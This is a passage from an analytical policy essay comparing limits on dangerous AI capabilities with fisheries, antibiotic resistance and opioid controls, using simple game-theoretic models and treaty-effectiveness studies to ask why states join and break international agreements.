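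Nobody has measured the real probability, and 0.95 is only an illustration. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a war or a commercial panic might tempt every holder to break the limit in the same year. Breaches that coincide would make the limit more likely to survive a given year. If all the holders broke it in the same years, it would survive any given year with probability 0.95, however many holders there were. In the worst case, no two holders would ever break it in the same year, and ten holders would keep it intact with probability 0.50. If each holder's own reliability really is 0.95, the true figure for ten holders must lie between these two.

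Each holder's probability of complying might fall as the number of holders grows, because a holder has less reason to comply when it expects others to cheat, and it will expect this more when there are more of them. Each month, more developers reach a given level of capability. Even if each holder's probability of complying stayed at 0.95 a year, independently of the others, a limit with three holders in its first year and ten in its second would survive both years with a probability of about 0.51.

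The arithmetic also depends on the assumption that one breach is enough to end the limit. Publishing the weights would end it. Selling a restricted function to too many customers is less likely to, because the company's government can order it to stop, as the United States did in June. Misuse inside a company falls between these cases, because the harm may be done before anyone finds out, but the capability has not spread. If negotiators could secure only one firm promise from every holder, it should probably be a promise not to publish the weights of models above some level of capability, because the limit can be repaired after other breaches.

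In the fishery, a slightly lower catch left enough fish for the stock to survive one cheat. An AI limit has no such reserve once the weights are public. The nearest equivalent is software that defenders have already repaired, because an attacker who gets the capability late will find fewer flaws to use.

### What AI use does run down

The capability may be intact after a million uses, but using it could still deplete other things people share, most likely defenders' time, public trust, and the chips and power that models run on. If so, the comparison with fish and antibiotics would be more apt than the argument implies.

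Defenders need time because finding a flaw is now much faster than fixing it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Human experts check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid flooding maintainers with false alarms. Carlini and colleagues promise to publish the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it, which for a flaw reported on 7 April means by 20 August. An open-weight equivalent released only four months after 7 April would have arrived about two weeks before that deadline. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

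The time before other developers catch up is scarce, but using the model doesn't shorten it. If every Glasswing partner had left Mythos Preview switched off, other developers would have caught up just as fast. A partner that scans its code makes the time more valuable and leaves no less of it for the others. A release to attackers can cut the time short, ending it for all defenders at once. A quota on the partners' use would therefore be a mistake, since they should use the model as much as they can before the time runs out.

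Using AI to find software flaws does deplete the supply of flaws. Once a maintainer fixes a vulnerability and users install the fix, no attacker can exploit it on their machines. But almost everyone wants that supply to run out, and programmers add to it whenever they write new code. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, as defenders did from fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software random data. The researchers concede that attackers could gain more in the short run if AI developers release models carelessly.

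Public trust is more like Hardin's pasture, a shared resource that bad conduct depletes. If a company releases a model carelessly and it causes a disaster, people may lose confidence in every company's models, though only that company profited from the early release. Something similar happened to the government's confidence in June 2026. Officials worried about the safeguards on an Anthropic model, and two weeks later OpenAI was restricting one of its own models at their request. Accidents and misuse damage trust, but ordinary use doesn't, and a hundred million uneventful conversations would probably increase it. Trust can also recover, though perhaps slowly. Protecting it is therefore a reason for common safety standards, but not for a cap on how much people use AI.

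Use depletes only two of the candidates, chips and power. A chip that is busy with one customer's task cannot work fully on another's, and nobody can use the same electricity twice. The shortage may be getting worse, since demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let most subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week and charged extra after that. It gave no reason, but scarce chips would be an obvious one.

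The owner of a chip can turn customers away, so computing time is a private good and prices can ration it. Chip time cannot be saved, and each hour brings a new supply, so heavy use today does not reduce next year's supply the way overfishing depletes fish stocks. If anything, it encourages companies to build more data centres. The power they use can raise other people's electricity bills and pollute the air. These are good reasons for energy policy, but they have little to do with whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to hack into a bank.

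Nothing on this list would justify dividing a safe total of AI use among all the world's users, as the ten fleets divided their catch. A limit can instead preserve a head start, which means that a small number of holders must all keep to it and that it protects less with each month that passes. The comparison in full is:

| | Fish stock | Antibiotic effectiveness | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
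| Does use leave less for others? | Yes, if the catch exceeds the stock's growth | Yes, as resistance spreads | No, although running a model takes chips and power |
| Can a holder exclude others? | Rarely on the open sea | From the pills, but hardly from their effectiveness | Yes, until someone publishes, steals, copies or rediscovers it |
| How many parties must comply? | Every fleet that fishes the stock | Most countries, with their doctors, pharmacies and farmers | A few companies and their governments at first, then more each month |
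| Is a breach reversible? | Usually, if the fleets cut their catch in time | Slowly, and for some drugs perhaps never | Yes for access to a company's servers, no for published weights |
| What can one defector do? | Ruin the stock over many years | Breed resistance that spreads abroad, while suffering much of it at home | End the limit for everyone in a day by publishing the weights |

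## Why states join agreements and why they cheat

An AI limit holds only while every state with a capable developer complies, and each of those states has a reason to free ride, which means benefiting from the others' restraint without exercising any. If 19 states keep a dangerous hacking model off the market, the twentieth is safer even if it lets its own company sell one, and that company can gain customers by selling it.

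No authority can deal with free riders between countries the way courts and police can within one. The economist Scott Barrett starts from this fact in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each state must find it in its own interest to join and to stay.

### Four ways to fail

An agreement can go wrong in four ways:

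- States don't join.
- They join, but the treaty requires nothing that they weren't already doing.
- They break it while remaining members.
- They leave, often quite lawfully.

A state that publishes the weights of a restricted model breaks its promise. If it first withdraws from the agreement with six months' notice, publishing them may be legal, but the other members are just as exposed.

Fixing one failure can also make another worse. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must secure broad participation, compliance and deep emissions cuts together. Nearly every state joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and every member complied, but it did not require any of them to cut emissions. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) studied more than 200 environmental treaties and found that specific obligations deterred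 states from joining, while provisions for monitoring and enforcement did not. This is mildly encouraging for an AI limit, which would need a lot of monitoring, although states may accept strict monitoring most readily when a treaty demands little.

### A model with 20 states

A simple model shows how free riding limits the size of an agreement. The model has 20 identical states. When a state restrains its AI companies, it loses 3.5 units, and every state, itself included, gains 1. A state acting alone would lose more than it gained, so it does not restrain its companies. If all 20 did, each would gain 20 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 16.5 each and 330 in total.

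Some of the states might form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members as a group. If it has k members, a member that restrains itself loses 3.5, while each of the k members, including itself, gains 1. The coalition therefore benefits from restraint only if it has at least four members. In general, if c is the loss to the state that restrains itself and b is the benefit to each state, the coalition needs at least c/b members, rounded up to a whole number.

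With four members, each receives a benefit of 4 and gives up 3.5 through its own restraint, so it gains 0.5. If one left, the other three would each receive only 3, which is less than the 3.5 they give up, so they would abandon restraint. The state that left would then get nothing, so it stays.

A fifth member, by contrast, does better by leaving. In a coalition of five, each member gains 1.5. If one leaves, the other four carry on because they still gain from restraint, and the one that left gets 4 without restraining itself. It loses a benefit of 1 but saves a cost of 3.5. The same holds for every larger coalition. Even with all 20 states inside and gaining 16.5 each, a state that left would get 19.

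The agreement therefore settles at four members. Each member gains 0.5 and each of the 16 outsiders gains 4, for a total of 66, a fifth of the gain from full cooperation.

If restraint costs 19.5 instead, the coalition needs 20 members. Everyone joins, and nobody leaves, since the other 19 would immediately stop. Participation and compliance are perfect. But each state gains only 0.5, so the whole agreement is worth 10. Someone who judged agreements by their signatures would rate this one five times as highly as the agreement with four members, though it produces less than a sixth of the gain. The pattern holds across other costs:

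| Cost of restraint | Members | Total gain from the agreement | Total gain if all 20 restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 37 | 370 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 66 | 330 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 105 | 210 |
| 15.5 | 16 | 72 | 90 |
| 19.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

States get most of the possible gain from cooperating only when that gain is small. In a 1994 article, Barrett reached a similarly pessimistic result with two more elaborate models, in which self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

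Real states differ, and for AI the differences may make cooperation easier. Suppose that only the United States and China have the capability, and that restraint by either one benefits each of them by 3 but sets back the one showing restraint by 3.5. Neither would act alone. If both act, each gains 2.5. If one left the agreement, the other would also abandon restraint, so both stay and get the full gain. Barrett adds in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that small groups of neighbours deal with one another often, which makes it easier to respond in kind to good and bad behaviour. Two superpowers also deal with each other often. The advantage of a small group shrinks as other developers catch up and the group grows.

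The model also assumes that each state's restraint is worth something on its own. That isn't true of a promise not to publish weights, because one breach can end the limit for everyone. Suppose that each of the 20 states gets a benefit of 20 if all of them keep the promise, and nothing otherwise. If the others keep the promise, a state that breaks it gains 3.5 and loses 20, so it has no temptation to free ride. The risk is giving up 3.5 for nothing because another state broke the promise. A state should keep it if it thinks the chance that all the others will do so is above 3.5/20, or 17.5 per cent. Good verification could do much to solve this problem of trust, but it would not help with a state that wants the capability to spread, perhaps because its own companies are behind.

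### Penalties, payments and thresholds

Trade penalties change the model most. With a cost of 3.5 and a benefit of 1, as before, a state that joins a working coalition loses a net 2.5. Now suppose that each member restricts its trade with outsiders, leaving every outsider worse off by 0.2 per member. Joining lets a state escape this penalty, which is 2.4 when there are 12 members, too little to make it join, but 2.6 when there are 13, which is enough. Each new member then increases the penalty for the remaining outsiders, until all 20 states have joined.

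But with only four members, the penalty is 0.8 and no other state joins. The same rule can leave an agreement at four members or bring it to 20, and diplomats have to get it to 13. Barrett describes this as turning participation into a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what the others are doing. Restraint is still a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does better by cheating whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone cheats than if no one does. A state might therefore join to escape the penalty and then quietly break the rules.

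Penalties usually also hurt the states that impose them. In the model, each member gains only 1 from a holdout's restraint, so a member that would lose more than that by cutting off trade has little reason to carry out the threat. In a 2008 article, Barrett warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy for this purpose.

The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that they broke its rules. The European Union then threatened tariffs of its own on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had been closely contested in the previous presidential election. The threat worked, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Neither side considered leaving the WTO, because members enjoy low trade barriers that they can deny to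 outsiders. An AI limit would be much easier to sustain if membership came with a comparable benefit, such as reliable access to advanced chips.

Paying states to join can enlarge a coalition, but it doesn't remove the members' reason to leave. A fifth state gets 4 by staying outside the coalition of four and would get 1.5 inside, so it needs a payment of 2.5 to join. If the four members split that payment, each pays 0.625 and is left with 0.875, which is better than the 0.5 it gets without the fifth state. But any one of them could then leave, let the other four states carry on, and get 4 without paying anything.

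Barrett therefore concludes that payments alone have virtually no effect on what a self-enforcing agreement can sustain. They are more useful when states differ, because rich states with a lot to gain can pay poor ones to take part, as they did under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Consistent with this, Bernauer and colleagues found that promises of assistance increased participation in environmental treaties. The hard part is making sure that the rich states pay.

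A third device is a minimum number of ratifications, below which the treaty binds nobody. If the minimum is 20, every state should join, because each gets 16.5 with the treaty and nothing without it. But if one refuses, the other 19 would still gain 15.5 each by going ahead. The holdout knows this, so it can wait for them to change the rule and then gain 19. Their threat to abandon the treaty is believable only when going ahead would leave them worse off than giving up, which happens when only three members remain. The coalition therefore stabilises at four. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a condition of this kind, and Barrett thinks it did little to change what states did.

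### Mistakes or choices

States mostly keep to the treaties they join. The American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took this as evidence that fear of cheating is overdone. In their view, most breaches are innocent and happen because the rules are unclear, the state lacks the capacity to carry them out, or its economy or society has changed in ways it could not control. They therefore argued that governments should treat a breach as a problem to solve together, by settling disputes, giving technical and financial help, and making every state's conduct more visible.

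They also had practical objections to punishment. Only powerful states can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work best against weak ones. Retaliation may also provoke more retaliation and do more harm than the original breach. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement*, a 2006 article, quotes their view that putting sanctions into treaties is "largely a waste of time".

The best-known reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) accepts that compliance is high but argues that this is because treaties require so little. They imagine a school board member who supported spending cuts that left her district's orchestras with far fewer rehearsals. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no such cuts, hears about as few mistakes in both, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have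 switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent, agree to cut them, and punish cheating by suspending the treaty for a time. Suspending it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment must last longer. Even if a single breach ended the treaty for ever, the two countries could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Ostrom found no real community that punished so harshly, so the limit in practice is presumably lower.

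Compliance rates cannot settle this dispute, because both sides expect them to be high. Downs and colleagues propose two tests that could.

One way to test Chayes and Chayes's view is to look for deep treaties with weak enforcement, which should be common if they are right. Downs and colleagues searched US arms control agreements since 1945 and found few. For example, SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, enforcement became stronger as the rules became stricter. Under the GATT, the older trade agreement, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling. When governments created the WTO and cut trade barriers further, they made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

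START is a difficult case for the argument by Downs and colleagues that deep agreements need a way to punish cheating, because it cut nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent and had no provisions for punishment. They reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaty. That is reasonable, but the same reply could be used to dismiss almost any deep treaty as a counterexample, since states tend to sign deep treaties when their politics are changing.

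The other test is why states commit the breaches that do occur. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but it built two of nearly 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by a fifth. Neither unclear wording nor a lack of capacity explains these breaches, since building an oversized ship takes capacity. Most breaches of the GATT also looked deliberate, with governments protecting politically influential farmers and manufacturers.

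Downs and colleagues suggest that governments even prefer weak penalties. A leader wants other countries to follow the rules most of the time but wants to be able to break them when an important group at home demands it. So governments set penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency. A government negotiating an AI limit might want the same freedom in case of war.

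These examples refute the claim that breaches are hardly ever deliberate, but they do not show how common deliberate breaches are, because Downs and colleagues chose prominent cases. Following many states under one treaty would give better evidence. It would support Chayes and Chayes if the breaches came mostly from poor states and stopped when help arrived, and Downs if they came from capable states and increased whenever cheating became more profitable. Cases in which several things changed at once do not help much. For instance, oil tankers began to comply with pollution rules when compliance became easier to inspect and violations became costlier.

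If the United States or China broke an AI limit, inability to comply would be a poor excuse, because either government can find out what its largest data centres are doing. Unclear rules are a much more serious problem. If a treaty doesn't say whether an internal test counts as deployment, honest governments could interpret it differently, and a dishonest one could cheat and claim it had misunderstood.

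### Measuring what treaties do

One can judge treaties by whether they achieve their purpose rather than by how often states breach them. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had tried to measure treaties' effects. They pooled 82 of the studies, which gave 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

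Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that their authors intended. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many treaties in each field had enforcement mechanisms:

| Field | Treaties evaluated | With enforcement | Overall measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Positive |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | None detectable |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | None detectable |

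Some treaties may have done harm. For example, studies have associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring the treaties.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement through sanctions such as financial penalties or expulsion was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association, which counts against the argument of Chayes and Chayes, who relied heavily on transparency. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

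That is too strong, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had any enforcement, as the table shows, and both were environmental. We can't tell from two treaties whether enforcement or something else about them made the difference. The trade treaties are a better comparison because nearly half had enforcement, and Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they worked with or without it. This doesn't prove that enforcement is useless in trade, since a country that raises its tariffs can expect others to raise theirs whether or not a treaty provides for it. But it suggests that what members gain from a treaty, and can lose, may matter more than a formal penalty clause.

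There are other reasons for caution about the review's method. To compare results as different as child labour and trade flows, the researchers converted each estimated effect into a z-statistic by dividing it by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A z-statistic rises with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect. In a simple case, the same effect that gives a z-statistic of 1 in a sample of 100 gives 10 in a sample of 10,000. Trade statistics are plentiful, so some of the advantage of trade treaties could come from having more data. Failing to detect an effect also does not show that there is none, especially with only five environmental treaties. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties have either not worked or not been studied well enough, which is a weaker claim than the title of the 2022 review.

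The most serious difficulty in measuring a treaty's effect, raised by Downs and colleagues, is that states choose which treaties to join, so members differ from non-members before the treaty does anything. Studies will overestimate the effect if the states that join already meant to change, and underestimate it if states join when a problem is getting worse. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a 2005 article, accepts that this bias is real but argues that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them afterwards. The same bias affects studies of enforcement, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

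In the review's favour, Hoffman and colleagues judged only two of the 82 pooled studies to be at serious risk of bias. The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, records that they also planned their comparisons by field and by enforcement before seeing the results, rather than searching the data for whichever pattern looked best.

They found the largest effects in studies that measured from the date of signing. In his summary for Democracy Without Borders, Steven Hoffman reports much smaller effects from ratification and none from the date when the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. The pattern also fits the problem of selection, since governments may sign when they have already decided to change. If that is the main reason, an AI treaty would mostly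 record restraint that its members had already chosen, and it would do little to restrain a member that changed its mind.

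## How health agreements have been kept and broken

Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report outbreaks and avoid overreacting to those in other countries. They have also promised, in a series of declarations, to slow antimicrobial resistance. Since 1961, a drug convention has capped the amount of morphine and other opioids that each country may make or import. Countries have probably complied best with the opioid cap, but many patients in poor countries still get no pain relief.

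### The duty to report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. Governments adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003 had shown that the old rules, which covered only a few named diseases, were useless against a new one. A government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak. It must then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes:

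- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Oddly, the question about restrictions gives a country a stronger duty to report an outbreak the more likely the country is to suffer for reporting it.

The WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency and issue temporary recommendations, which states don't have to follow. A state may also take stricter measures than the WHO recommends, but Article 43 requires that they rest on scientific evidence and that they not restrict travel or intrude on people more than a reasonable alternative that would give the same protection. If the measures keep travellers out or delay them for more than a day, the state has to tell the WHO within 48 hours and explain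 why. Article 43 only lets the WHO ask the state to reconsider, so Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) overstates the duty when it says the state must revise or remove measures that the WHO finds unjustified.

Some states broke the regulations because they could not keep them, which is the kind of innocent breach Chayes and Chayes had in mind. By 2012, every party had to have the laboratories and surveillance needed to detect outbreaks, but only 42 of the 196 reported that they did, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*. After an extension to 2014, the number rose to 64. Sierra Leone was still not among them when Ebola arrived that year, and its weak health system helped the virus to spread.

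### Travel bans

Any government can leave a border open, so lack of capacity does not explain why governments break the rule on travel. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* records that several WHO members disregarded the organization's recommendations during the swine flu of 2009, the first emergency under the regulations.

In August 2014, the WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa and advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, looked up the rules of every party in March and April 2015 and found usable information on 187. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola and 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, a combined 31 per cent. Africa and the Americas accounted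 for 33 of the 43 bans, and Europe for only one.

Some of the measures made little medical sense. Eight states demanded a certificate that the traveller was free of Ebola, although symptoms can take three weeks to appear and a test can miss the virus until the third day of symptoms. Iraq asked almost everyone arriving from the affected countries for a certificate but exempted holders of diplomatic passports, who could also be infected.

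The 58 states did not necessarily break the law. Article 43 allows stricter measures that meet its conditions, and Rhymer and Speare compared the measures with the WHO's advice, not with those conditions. They relied on travel or news websites for about a quarter of the countries, so some entries may be wrong.

Breaches are even harder to count for COVID-19. On 30 January 2020, the WHO declared an emergency and recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. A week later it knew of 72 states that had imposed travel restrictions, only 23 of which had reported them. The missing reports are better evidence of disregard for the rules than the restrictions are, because sending a notice within 48 hours requires no scientific judgement. By late April, the UN's tourism agency found restrictions at every destination in the world. The number of breaches can't be worked out from that figure, because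 the disease was by then spreading almost everywhere and many of the measures had become easier to defend.

Governments reacted similarly in 2026. On 17 May, the WHO declared an emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a form of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) recommended neither suspending flights nor refusing entry to travellers from the two countries. According to advice published by PAHO (2026), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, restrictions on travel and trade usually come from fear and "have no basis in science".

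Within days, the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. Canada shut out residents of all three countries for 90 days. Uganda, whose own travellers were being turned away, closed its border with Congo. MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* also lists bans by Jordan, Bahrain and the Bahamas. Chadha's *Planning an international trip?* has a longer list that includes the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Mauritius, though some countries on it only screened or monitored arrivals.

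Travel bans have a limited basis in science. According to a summary of studies of past outbreaks in Völkerrechtsblog, travel restrictions delay the spread of a disease rather than prevent it, and the effect soon fades. A few weeks' delay can help a government prepare its hospitals. But monitoring travellers for 21 days may provide most of the same benefit, and a ban that does no better than monitoring fails the legal test.

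### What Kenya got for reporting

Kenya confirmed its first Ebola case on 6 October 2026 and notified the WHO within 24 hours, according to Jean Kaseya, director-general of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), in The Standard's *Africa CDC backs Kenya's Ebola response, criticises Saudi Arabia's travel restrictions*. Saudi Arabia then stopped its citizens from travelling to Kenya, stopped issuing visas to Kenyans, and barred entry to anyone who had been in Kenya in the previous 21 days. Kenya's health ministry said that every infection belonged to one cluster, around a man who had come from Congo, and that the virus was not spreading in the wider community. In allAfrica's *Africa CDC Stands With Kenya* (2026), the agency accepted Saudi Arabia's responsibility to protect its people but asked it to lift the restrictions.

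Uganda's experience was similar. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports that the country had only 20 confirmed cases and that the WHO and Africa CDC confirmed the end of its outbreak on 27 August. Kaseya had already asked the United States to lift its restrictions, saying that countries should not be "punished" for openness, according to NDTV's *Ebola Travel Restrictions On Uganda Should End, Says Africa CDC*. In October, the United States extended its travel notice for Uganda by another 30 days.

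The American reasons were serious. People kept crossing into Uganda from Congo, some of them to seek medical care, and the man who brought the virus to Kenya had flown there from Kampala, Uganda's capital. *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan* (Sekyi, 2026) also notes that the United States left Kenya off the notice, so it did not penalise every country that reported a case.

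A rough calculation shows why a government might hide an outbreak. Suppose it would lose 10 units from other countries' travel bans if it reported the outbreak, but gain outside help worth 2. If it hides the outbreak and is found out, it faces the same bans and loses another 5 in trust. Reporting therefore leads to a net loss of 8, while hiding leads to an expected loss of 15 multiplied by the chance of discovery. The expected loss from hiding is smaller when that chance is below 8/15, or about 53 per cent.

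If the help were worth 5 instead of 2, the government should report whenever the chance of discovery was above a third. Milder reactions would lower the threshold further, to 22 per cent if the loss from bans were only 4 and the help were still worth 2. The WHO can also make discovery more likely, because it is allowed to act on news reports and other unofficial sources. The calculation leaves out the harm that a hidden outbreak does at home, which is often the best reason to report one.

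*World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (Tasamba, 2026) reports the WHO chief's warning that restrictions could discourage openness. This is plausible but hard to prove, because successful concealment leaves no record. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had closed their borders to its travellers. Kenya still reported after seeing this and watching Uganda's troubles for months.

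Restrictions may also make an outbreak harder to track. Africa CDC's *Statement on United States (US) Travel Restrictions* warns that they push people onto unmonitored, informal routes. The man who carried the virus to Kenya had entered Uganda by such a route, though there is no evidence that he took it because of a ban.

Kenya and Saudi Arabia appear on Rhymer and Speare's list of states that barred travellers in 2015. A government may well dislike travel bans when it has an outbreak and impose them when another country does. A state that imposes one risks little. Rhymer and Speare found no clear negative consequences for states that disregarded the WHO's recommendations, and the WHO relies on peer pressure and publicity.

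### New rules, same incentives

WHO members amended the regulations in June 2024. They added a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", a committee to help states carry out the rules, and a mechanism to coordinate funding. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) calls the improvements significant, especially for detecting threats early and getting access to money and medical supplies. If so, they should give states more reason to report outbreaks. But the members added no penalty for unjustified travel bans.

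The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in states that had rejected them, including the United States, Italy and Israel. The American government said the amendments threatened national sovereignty, and in January 2026 it left the WHO. Its money had helped pay for the system that reporting depends on. According to Völkerrechtsblog, thousands of community health workers lost their jobs because the United States cancelled about 80 per cent of its global health awards, and American officials did not learn of the 2026 epidemic until it had crossed a border. By mid-November, the epidemic had caused more than 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO (2026)).

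The members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It is meant to be legally binding, but no state has been able to sign it because, according to the WHO, members must first finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes. In return, they would get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies made using those samples and sequences.

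Each side has something it can withhold. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because it expected companies to use them for vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Poorer countries now fear the same outcome. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to pathogens' genetic sequences. Nobody could then hold a company to its obligations, because nobody would know which sequences it had used. Drug companies and researchers have reason to worry that contracts and registration would slow them down in an emergency.

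The annex to the Pandemic Agreement was due in May 2026. Governments missed that date and all backed more time, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. In September they were still discussing which microbes the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the campaign group Third World Network in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations agreed there was no reason to rush. The new target is May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. Governments adopted the general text but left the hardest exchange for later, which has kept the whole agreement from taking effect.

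### Antibiotics: plans without restraint

In May 2015, WHO members adopted a Global Action Plan on antimicrobial resistance and promised to have national plans within two years. Most eventually wrote one, and the WHO counted 178 countries with plans by late 2023. But only 27 per cent of countries said they were carrying theirs out effectively, and only 11 per cent had set aside money for it in the national budget. Governments report these figures themselves, so the real record may be worse.

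The UN General Assembly's political declaration of September 2024 added some numbers:

- Deaths associated with drug-resistant bacteria should fall by 10 per cent by 2030. The starting point is the estimate for 2019, which Imperial College London's *Understanding antimicrobial resistance* gives as 4.95 million.
- At least 60 per cent of countries should have funded plans by 2030.
- At least 70 per cent of the antibiotics used in human medicine worldwide should come from the WHO's "Access" group, which are mostly first-choice drugs with a lower risk of breeding resistance.

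None of these targets sets a limit for an individual country, so if deaths fall by 5 per cent instead of 10, nobody will be able to say which government broke its commitment.

The target for Access drugs also limits the mix of antibiotics rather than the amount. A country that uses 100 doses, half of them from the Access group, could reach 70 per cent by replacing 20 of the other doses with Access drugs. It could also keep all its current doses and add 67 Access doses, since 117 out of 167 is 70 per cent, but its total use would rise by two-thirds. That might be a good result in a country where many infections go untreated, but it would not restrain antibiotic use. An early draft of the declaration proposed cutting antimicrobial use in farming by 30 per cent. In the final text, governments agree to strive to reduce it "meaningfully", with no figure.

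People are taking more antibiotics. Extrapolating from sales data for 67 countries, Eili Klein and colleagues estimated in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024 that people worldwide took 49.3 billion daily doses in 2023, about a fifth more than in 2016. Part of the increase is welcome, because it includes patients who used to go without. By contrast, the World Organisation for Animal Health reported that antimicrobial use in animals fell by 5 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The fall was particularly large in Europe, where the European Union has banned antibiotics as growth promoters since 2006. Binding law may have helped there, although European farmers had begun to cut back earlier.

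Governments found it easier to write plans than to reduce antibiotic use. A ministry can write a plan in an office at little cost, and the WHO can count it. To use fewer antibiotics, a government has to change what doctors, pharmacists and farmers do every day. Imperial College London describes a resident doctor late in the day who isn't sure whether a patient has an infection, while the consultant wants a decision and the patient expects treatment. A declaration in New York doesn't make it easier for that doctor to hold off on prescribing.

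Restraint is also hard to measure. A hospital that uses a lot of antibiotics may be prescribing them carefully, and one that reports little resistance may simply do few tests. Governments had no quota to exceed, and without sanctions they risked little by leaving their plans unfunded.

### Opioids: a cap on something that can be locked away

Opioids such as morphine are a closer match for AI capabilities, because whoever holds them can refuse to hand them over. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 depends on this. Each year, every government estimates how much of each drug its patients and researchers will need and sends the figures to the International Narcotics Control Board, a body of 13 independent experts. The estimates then limit supply. In a year, a country may make and import no more than the sum of what it

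- consumes for medicine and science, up to its estimate;
- turns into other drugs;
- exports;
- adds to its stocks, including any special government stocks.

Suppose a country needs 40 kilograms of morphine for patients, 100 to convert into codeine, 30 to export and 10 to store. It may make or import a total of 180 kilograms. If it obtains 200 and still has the extra 20 at the end of the year, the board deducts them from the next year's limit.

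Every international shipment needs approval from both the importing and exporting governments, so a trafficker would have to deceive both to divert one. The importing government issues a certificate, and the exporting government authorises the shipment only after seeing that certificate. Both report their trade to the board, which can compare the two sets of records.

The system covers even states that refuse to take part. If a state sends no estimate, the board makes one for it, and parties may not knowingly export more than that amount to it. The main suppliers can therefore apply the limit to a non-party without its consent, if they all belong to the convention. This partly solves the free-rider problem. The board can also recommend that parties stop trading drugs with a country that seriously endangers the convention's aims. Neither the WHO's framework nor the antimicrobial declarations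 provide for such a sanction.

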